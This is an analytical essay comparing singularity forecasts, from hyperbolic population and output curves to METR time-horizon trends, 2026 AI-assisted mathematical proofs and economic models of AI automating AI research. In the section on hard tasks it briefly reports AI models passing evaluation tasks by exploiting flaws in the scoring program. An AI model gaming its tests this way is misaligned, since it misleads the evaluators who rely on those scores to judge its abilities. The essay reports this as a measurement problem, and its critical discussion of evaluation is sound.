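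Researchers still disagree about what replaced the hyperbola. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) finds that von Foerster's curve best describes the first 290 years of the industrial era, and that growth then shifted to a different pattern over the past six decades. Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a population peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and puts the current population at 8.3 billion, already above Yakovenko's peak. This doesn't quite refute Yakovenko's forecast, which was fitted to World Bank figures that are slightly lower than the UN's, but a few more years of data should show whether it is right.

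There is also a mathematical reason to distrust the last stretch of the curve. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola as an approximation to a more general growth equation, and the approximation holds only while the feedback is weak. The feedback is strong close to the singular date, so the formula is least reliable near the date it predicts.

### From people to ideas

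Von Foerster's team gave only a loose reason why a larger population should grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer gave a better one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something. Any number of people can use the same invention, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. For most of history, better technology didn't make people much richer for long, because they had more surviving children until incomes fell back. Population then grows in step with technology, so its growth rate is proportional to its size, and e = 1.

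Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. The growth rate rose by roughly half a percentage point for each extra billion people. At that rate, starting with three billion people in 1960, the formula gives an infinite population about 67 years later, in 2027. This is hardly independent confirmation of von Foerster's date, since both fits describe much the same history. Kremer made no such forecast, and in his full model birth rates fall once people become rich enough, which prevents the explosion.

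His more interesting evidence comes from comparing isolated regions rather than from the growth curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions. By about 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Five cases with different climates, crops and animals can't prove much, but they make the link between population and ideas more believable.

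The same reasoning gives a steeper curve for total output, which is population times output per person. If both factors grow hyperbolically, their product grows like 1 divided by the square of the time left. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds this pattern in world GDP from the year 1 to 1973. Hyperbolic population growth had already begun to fade by 1973.

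### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson fitted similar data with three successive exponential modes: hunting, farming and industry. His series for world output covers about two million years. Output doubled roughly every 230,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The growth rate was steady within each mode and rose by a factor of about 60 to 250 at each change.

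Each mode is exponential, so output never becomes infinite. But another jump of the same size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months, which most people would probably call a singularity. Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

You can get a rougher date from his observation that each mode multiplied output by a few hundred before the next one took over. If the factor is 300 and output now doubles every 20 years, the date depends on when you think the industrial mode began. World output has grown about 130-fold since 1820, so starting there puts the next mode around 2050. It has grown only about 45-fold since 1900, so starting there gives about 2080. The pattern also rests on just two earlier transitions, and we can't infer from them what would cause a third.

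### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil extrapolates the price of computing instead of population or output. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the number of calculations per second that $1,000 could buy, from the mechanical calculators of around 1900 through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his figures, this number doubled every three years early in the century, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and every year by 2000. He attributes this to people using each generation of tools to build the next, and to the industry attracting more money as it grows.

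Kurzweil fitted a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. This curve grows faster than any ordinary exponential but is still finite at every date, so he gets his dates by choosing a threshold and finding the year when the curve crosses it. In the 2001 essay, he put the computing power of one human brain at 2×10^16 calculations per second. He predicted that $1,000 would buy that much around 2023, and the computing power of the whole human race around 2049. He later chose 2045 for the singularity in much the same way.

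Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for about $1,600, does about 5×10^13 standard calculations per second for each $1,000, about 400 times too few for the first of these crossings. With the less precise arithmetic that AI programs use, the gap is a factor of about twenty. Prices kept falling, but the fall did not accelerate as Kurzweil expected. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022) that computing power per dollar had doubled only about every two and a half years since 2006.

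The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis made a more general objection in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He argued that growth in nature follows S-curves, which look exponential early on. In the simplest version, something that has reached a tenth of its ceiling still grows at nine-tenths of its original rate, and noisy data can easily hide so small a slowdown. Modis had fitted an S-curve to major turning points in the history of life and technology, and concluded that the pace of change was at its peak around the end of the twentieth century and would now slow down.

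Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new one takes over when the old one reaches its limit, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. The five computing technologies so far support his argument, but they don't guarantee a sixth, and a chain of S-curves can itself bend into a larger one. Modis's peak around 2000 is not much firmer than Kurzweil's 2045, because it is very hard to estimate a ceiling before growth has clearly begun to slow. World population gives each of them some support, since its growth didn't fit an S-curve for nearly three centuries but then began to slow.

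Kurzweil's other famous chart is much weaker evidence. It plots the time between each major event and the next, from the origin of life to the personal computer, against how long ago the event happened, on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line that heads towards the present. But people remember recent events in finer detail, so a list might include both the telephone and the computer, a century apart, and treat a hundred million years of evolution as one step. Kevin Kelly pointed out in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that you could draw the same chart at any earlier time and find the singularity arriving then.

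Kurzweil replies that he combined fifteen lists from different sources, including an encyclopaedia and a museum, and that they all show the same pattern. This would answer a charge that he picked the events to suit himself, but not Kelly's objection, because all fifteen compilers lived in the present and would share the same bias. The computing chart doesn't have this problem, since nobody has to decide which events are important.

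### Roodman's random explosions

Fitting one smooth curve gives a date but no good way to judge how surprising a departure from the curve is. David Roodman tried to fix this in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. He used estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BC to 2019. His model has the same feedback as the hyperbolic equation but adds random shocks. A lucky century makes the economy larger, which makes later growth faster, so the effects of luck build up.

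Because of the shocks, the model gives a range of explosion dates, with a median of 2047. Roodman took the infinite output to mean that the economy is unstable over the long run and that something outside the model must intervene, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that growth can use up, some paths ended in collapse.

The model fits recent decades badly. Roodman estimates e at about 0.55. With that value and no shocks, an explosion in 2047 requires the economy to have been growing at 6.5% a year in 2019, but it was growing at about 3%. Starting from 3%, the same formula gives 2080. The model overpredicts growth probably for the same reason von Foerster's curve failed, which is that extra output in rich countries stopped leading to more people.

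The ancient data are another weakness, as Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Nobody counted the world's population or measured its output in 5000 BC, so figures for early output are mostly population guesses multiplied by income guesses. The economist Brad DeLong, whose series Hanson used, estimated early incomes partly from population growth. A smooth hyperbola through such data may reflect the assumptions behind the estimates.

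The data are poor, but growth has certainly accelerated. If population had grown by 1% a year since the year 1 to reach today's eight billion, it would have started at fewer than twenty people. Growth must therefore have been far slower in the ancient world than in the twentieth century. We can't tell from the data whether it sped up smoothly, as Roodman assumes, or in a few jumps, as Hanson assumes. This makes the date very uncertain, because a smooth curve gives some guide to the next acceleration, while a jump could come at almost any time.

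### Whether AI could repair the broken link

If falling birth rates ended hyperbolic growth, AI might restart it. Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) describes the old loop as one in which people produced technology and technology supported more people. The Industrial Revolution let machines replace some of the missing workers, but turning wealth into researchers remained slow because people still had to raise and educate them, and rich people were having fewer children. AI could remove that step by turning money directly into researchers. Output would buy computers, which would do research that raised output.

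This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks the failure of the 2026 prediction settles the matter. It explains why growth accelerated for so long, why the acceleration stopped, and what is missing now. But it requires AI that can do nearly all of the work, since any necessary task that still needs people would limit the rest. It also doesn't support the old dates. A restored loop would have its own growth rate and its own e, and the time to the singularity would be 1 divided by their product. Neither number comes from the history of farming and childbirth. The countdown would start in the year AI became good enough at research, which can't be predicted from curves of past population or output.

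William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, looked for signs that such a loop was forming. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (first circulated in 2015, published in 2021), he defined the singularity as growth passing 20% a year. He reasoned that it could come about in two ways. Consumers could shift their spending towards information products, whose productivity rises fastest, or computers could replace workers so well that the economy could grow by adding more computers. He used seven tests, mostly on American data:

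- On the demand side, whether information products take a growing share of spending. They would if people readily swapped other goods for them as they got cheaper.
- Whether productivity growth is speeding up.
- Whether capital, meaning machines, buildings and software, takes a growing share of national income. If computers replaced workers, income would move from wages to the owners of computers.
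- Whether the stock of capital is rising relative to output, as it must if capital is to do more of the work.
- Whether the prices of capital goods are falling faster than before.
- Whether computers and software make up a growing share of all capital.
- Whether wages are growing faster, as they should while the remaining workers have ever more machines to work with.

Two of the seven tests passed, those for the share of capital in income and the share of computers and software in capital. Both shares were rising so slowly that, if the trends continued, the singularity would still be a century or more away. The other five tests showed no sign of it.

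Nordhaus's data end before the recent surge in AI, so someone should run the tests again. A deeper problem is that the tests would detect computers replacing workers across the whole economy over decades. If AI went from a poor substitute for researchers to a good one within a couple of years, the national accounts would hardly show it in advance, because researchers are a tiny part of the workforce. The results are strong evidence that no economy-wide explosion was building before 2020, but much weaker evidence against one that starts inside a few AI companies.

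## Dates from trends in AI capability

An explosion that began inside a few AI companies would show up in tests of AI systems long before it showed up in the national accounts. Many recent predicted dates come from extrapolating trends in these test scores, most often METR's time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most AI benchmarks are poorly suited to tracking trends because models go from failing a test to near-perfect scores within a few years, and the harder test that replaces it has a different scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR got around this by measuring tasks of very different difficulty by how long they take a skilled person. The original tasks ranged from single steps in a programmer's day, which take 1 to 30 seconds, to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

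METR pays people to attempt the tasks. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, they earned extra for speed or success, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out. You can write the curve as

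p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The exponent b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. A model with a five-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person five hours, and many five-hour jobs outside software are beyond it entirely.

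| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
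| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | 16 hours or more | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | |

Most of the figures from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. The last row is less certain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes its figure of a working week from a report by the news site The Information. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, instead used Anthropic's internal capabilities index and got a similar figure of 30 to 40 hours for the best available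 models.

### How fast the horizon doubles

In January 2026, METR's trend line gave a doubling time of about 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Later estimates in 2026 were around four months. Faisal gives 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the November update. Growth seems to have sped up around 2024. These figures don't show the doubling time shrinking further since then, but they are too noisy to rule out a slow decline.

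A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, had already estimated about that pace, up from roughly threefold a year before 2024. It attributes the change to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies spent little on this at first and could increase their spending very quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing budget, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, so the post predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

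Forecasters who knew the trend well still guessed too low. When Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest horizon at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been too low. A horizon of a working week would be close to her 80% point with more than a month of the year left, though on a different set of tasks.

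The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks. Epoch estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model, so it can compare models that were never given the same test. The best score has recently risen steadily by 14 to 16 points a year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. By that rule, the horizon would double every 3.8 to 4.3 months. This agrees well with METR's trend, but it's only partly independent evidence, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

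### From a horizon to a date

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings, because 2^3.4 is a little over 10. Starting from Mythos Preview in spring 2026, the date depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Wait | Month-long horizon |
|---|---:|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | Early 2027 |
| About 4 months | 14 months | Mid-2027 |
| 196 days | 22 months | Early 2028 |

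If GPT-6 Astra did reach a 40-hour horizon in September 2026, the month-long horizon is two doublings away. Those doublings would take about seven months at the most recent pace and thirteen at the slowest, ending between spring and autumn 2027.

The starting level is as uncertain as the doubling time. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13. At four months per doubling, that range alone moves the date by 15 months.

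These dates do not mark a singularity, because a steady exponential never becomes vertical. Going from a month-long horizon to one of 80,000 hours, roughly a human career, would take nine more doublings, or about three years at four months each. Projecting a vertical curve from METR's data requires assuming that each doubling takes less time than the last, as the AI Futures Project does in some of its forecasts.

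The horizon could still help to date the point at which AI takes over AI research if we knew how long a horizon that required, but nobody has shown that a month is the right length. A month-long research project is one piece of a longer programme, in which someone decides what to try, notices that a result looks wrong, and drops work that isn't producing results. Second Thoughts made this point about the first version of the chart, which many people took to confirm that AI would replace most workers within five years.

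### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for 2027, in *Situational Awareness*, starts further back, with what goes into AI models. He counts progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and adds up three sources:

- Computing power used in training, which he put at about half an order of magnitude a year.
- Algorithmic efficiency, meaning better methods that get the same result from less computing. He put this at another half an order of magnitude a year.
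- "Unhobbling", his word for removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Examples are letting it reason at length before answering, or giving it a computer to work with. He didn't give this a rate.

He wrote that GPT-2 was about as capable as a preschool child and that GPT-4, four years later, was about as capable as a smart high-school student. The first two sources had contributed roughly four and a half to six orders of magnitude between the two models. He expected three to six more in the four years after GPT-4, with five as his best guess. He therefore expected another jump of similar size by the end of 2027, which would take models from the level of a smart high-school student to that of an expert who could do AI research.

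Training compute has grown slightly faster than he assumed. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 operations and that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26, an increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude in the 28 months between their releases. Algorithmic efficiency is harder to check. In 2024, Epoch researchers estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is close to his rate, but their plausible range ran from five to fourteen months. Their data also ended before his forecast began, and companies now publish little about their methods.

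Unhobbling has gone much as he described. In 2024 he pointed out that models could use only a few hundred words' worth of thought on a problem, and that letting them use millions might help as much as several orders of magnitude more training. Within months, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length. He also expected chatbots to become agents that work independently, like colleagues, and systems that can finish a week of programming are a large step towards that.

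The argument is weakest in its last step, which infers what jobs AI can do from orders of magnitude. Nothing guarantees that five more orders of magnitude will produce the same jump again, and the comparison with schoolchildren was not a measurement. GPT-4 knew far more than any high-school student but was much worse at correcting its own mistakes. A count of inputs can establish that AI will improve a lot by 2027, but showing that it will be able to do a researcher's job requires separate evidence.

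### Reliability

Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, since few employers would keep a programmer who failed half their tasks. Horizons at 80% success are much shorter. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* that, on METR's earlier set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours.

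But the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate, as even Witkin, one of the chart's harshest critics, accepts in *Against the METR graph*. A stricter standard therefore delays the predicted date without changing the growth rate. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, so the delay is two doublings, or about eight months.

The same ratio makes b equal to 1 in METR's curve. With that value, the model would succeed 99% of the time on tasks one ninety-ninth as long as its 50% horizon, or about ten minutes. At four months per doubling, the 99% horizon would lag the 50% horizon by a little over two years. This extrapolates the curve well beyond what the data can support, and Marcus notes that there are no measurements at 95% or 99%.

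Reliability matters less when wrong answers are easy to spot, because a model that is right half the time can try again. When they are hard to spot, somebody has to check every answer, which may take as long as doing the work.

### Tidy tasks

METR's tasks are well specified, and a program can score them. Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work, including that they involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, few require managing a scarce resource, and few penalize a single mistake. The programmers METR timed had general skill, but someone who already knows the code can be up to ten times faster.

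Naam argues that AI's time horizons are now far shorter on real work than on the test. He uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI to estimate an 80% horizon on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from ECI scores are 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google. If horizons on real work grew as fast as those on the test, a factor of 33 would put real work 20 months behind. Naam thinks they grow more slowly, in which case the lag gets longer every month.

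For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research, so the first result is more direct evidence about whether models can automate that research than another doubling of their time horizon on programming tasks would be. But METR tested public models, and companies may have better ones in-house.

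### Too few hard tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of those and estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that a good upper limit on a model's time horizon requires tasks the model fails, and Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest in the set. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

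The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR revised the set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89 with no change in the models, so part of the apparent acceleration came from the change in tasks.

Evaluators also have to decide whether a run counts as a success, a failure or not at all when a model passes by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR removed or rewrote some tasks partly because they were too easy to cheat on in this way. With 31 long tasks, three disputed ones make up about a tenth of the evidence at the top of the scale.

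When Mythos Preview came out, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that it had "broken" the chart. Marcus replied that plenty of room remained at 80% success. Both can be right, since a set of tasks may be too easy to measure the 50% horizon but still hard enough to measure the 80% horizon. The longer tasks in METR's November update solve this problem for now, but timing people on longer tasks costs more, so the completion times tend to be estimates.

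### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In mathematics, where a computer can check every step of an answer, AI systems have done work that would take a person much longer than a week. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each. One is to determine whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down even when the flow starts out smooth.

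On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity in the mathematical sense. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives both a written and a formal version of the proof, in which a shrinking vortex speeds up until its velocity becomes infinite in finite time. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, and took 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments.

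NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have learned little from its 166 pages. Judging by the 88 hours alone would also exaggerate the system's lead over people. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL, said everyone agreed this problem would be solved next. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on it for almost a year, with extensive help from AI, and had made a breakthrough on 15 August. According to Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of a solution. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on drafts that he and Alpöge had put into an OpenAI product. OpenAI denies drawing on their work.

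On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts. Roberts's *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* reports "more than 350" findings, while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports 706 significant ones. None solved another Millennium problem, and some papers later needed correction or withdrawal. The most admired was a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". The full Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which would tell mathematicians a great deal about how prime numbers are spread out. The weaker version says only that there are no zeros in a strip to one side of that line. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who proved it would win a Fields Medal at once, according to both Roberts and Hindustan Times' *AI Solved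 One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. He released 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checkers had accepted every step.

International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* says that after a Lean check, people must still confirm that the code states the right theorem and that no hidden assumption has slipped in. This is far easier than reading 17 million lines. The proof is therefore very probably right, but nobody can yet explain it. The Clay Institute requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years before it considers a prize. A rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used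 no AI, is also still under review.

Experts had not expected this so soon. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, who are forecasters with strong track records, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

### From proofs to research

Tao had said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. If the proof contains either, it will be hard to argue that AI can only recombine what people already know. Such a proof would also weaken the objection that trend-based dates are worthless because nobody can predict when the missing insights will come. It is unclear how much of the insight came from Claude. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising approach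 and credits Claude with rapid progress near the end.

Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI says he may be right, but suggests that systems able to solve it might be much less capable outside mathematics and coding, and might struggle to plan a wedding.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well for two reasons. People had already stated the problems exactly, so the systems never had to decide what was worth proving. Checking a proof also takes little work compared with finding one, so thousands of agents can fail without much harm as long as one succeeds. Easy checking also gives reinforcement learning a clear training signal.

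AI research is partly like this. You can measure whether a new training method is faster, but each measurement means training a model, and failed attempts use up computing power. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed cost roughly $2,500 in human work, and contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Six AI models then tried to speed up an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, and older models made no real gains.

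So a goal that a computer can score isn't enough to make research easy for AI. However, both of those models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and the gains went from none to some within about a year. If the next models improve at the contest as quickly as models improved at mathematics, the resources needed to check results are a smaller obstacle than they seem. If progress on the contest stalls while models solve more famous mathematical problems, the mathematical results are a poor guide to when AI will take over AI research.

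## Models of AI improving AI

If AI takes over AI research, progress should jump at once, because a company can run far more AI researchers, as copies of one model, than it can hire human ones. After that, progress keeps accelerating only if the AI researchers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in a few lines in 1996, and economists have since turned it into equations they can compare with data. The theoretical case for a vertical takeoff rests mainly on these equations.

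### Yudkowsky's series

Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the first steps of Yudkowsky's argument. Computing speed doubles every two years of work, so once AIs do the work, it doubles every two subjective years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. Faster chips fit those years into less and less calendar time, which gives the same series as Solomonoff's toy model from 1985:

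2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Both arguments assume that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, although chips have become much harder to improve. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Chip density doubled about 21 times over that period, while the number of researchers needed doubled only about four times, so each doubling of density took about 14% more research than the one before. Correcting for this makes each term in Yudkowsky's series 0.57 times the previous one instead of half, which raises the total only from 4 years to about 4.7.

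A more damaging assumption is that better chips require only thought. Engineers also have to build factories and run test batches, and thinking faster doesn't speed up that work. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky asked how much Intel's progress would slow if its engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018. He thought progress would neither fall back to its 1998 level nor become ten times faster. The computers in this example only help people think, whereas his series depends on researchers who themselves run on the chips.

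Recent models mostly leave out factories. They hold the number of chips fixed to test whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion by improving software alone.

### The condition for an explosion

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a given set of chips can do with it. Let E be research effort. Most of the models adapt an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 for economic growth:

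growth rate of S = k · E^a · S^(−b)

The exponent a sets how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent b sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as S rises, and keeping it steady requires adding more researchers.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of E gives

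growth rate of S = c · S^(a−b)

where c is a constant. If a is larger than b, the growth rate rises as software improves and the loop accelerates. If a is smaller, the loop fades. Researchers usually write the condition as r > 1, where r = a/b. This r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a−b), so the next doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. In the table, b is 1 and the first doubling takes one unit of time.

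| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 30 | Infinite |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | Infinite |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. The last row has the same pattern as Yudkowsky's series. When r is 1.2, the growth rate is proportional to S^0.2, so software has to become 100,000 times more efficient before it improves ten times as fast as at the start. An r slightly above 1 therefore gives an explosion that speeds up only slowly for a long time.

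The speed depends on b as well as r. With r at 1.2, lowering b from 1 to 0.5 raises the total time from 7.7 to about 15 times the length of the first doubling. This total over infinitely many doublings is only a guide, because Ord's point about the minimum length of each round applies here too.

Ord adds that the model describes a growing number of AI workers, not smarter ones. He calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on its own intelligence. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, thinks that treating the quality and quantity of workers as interchangeable makes an explosion look too easy. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), he points out that the model implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development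 of OpenAI's first GPT models.

### Estimates of r

If software has been improving at a steady rate, growing research effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, r is the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of E, and you can estimate r from historical data.

The figures from Bloom and colleagues give an r of about 5 for chips and about a third for the whole American economy. Ideas getting harder to find means only that b is above zero, and an explosion fails only if b is larger than a, though people often cite the paper as evidence against an explosion.

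Tadepalli collected published estimates of r for software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) studied computer chess. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, compared the growth of research on several kinds of software with how fast that software had improved. Two other estimates come from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

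| Estimate | Software | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

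Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models is the most favourable to an explosion, but they describe the evidence for increasing returns as very uncertain and call for experiments to replace this kind of calculation.

The estimates vary so much because both growth rates are poorly known. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates that the efficiency of AI training improves 3-fold a year for the main training stage alone, or 10-fold a year for the whole process. Other researchers estimate 1.5-fold a year for small models. If research effort triples every year, these rates give r values of 1, 2.1 and 0.4 respectively.

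Tadepalli's estimate also depends on what counts as effort. He uses the number of staff at AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year, but computing power for research has grown faster. If you count computing power too and assume that total effort triples each year, his estimate falls from 1.07 to 0.84, and the explosion fades instead of building slowly.

Tadepalli's own model has two conditions instead of one. Capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency on those tasks both have to rise fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow the rest of the research, while improving capability alone means a company spreads the same chips over more and more tasks. The slower of the two determines the pace in the long run.

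He estimates the return on capability from METR's time horizons. If you know how research work divides into short and long tasks, you can calculate how much more of it AI can do as the horizon lengthens. On his figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. This gives a return of 3.45, compared with 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

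When he drew his inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since the ranges come from noisy historical data. The simulation is most useful for showing what to measure, particularly efficiency growth. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, but 85% of the fifth with the fastest did.

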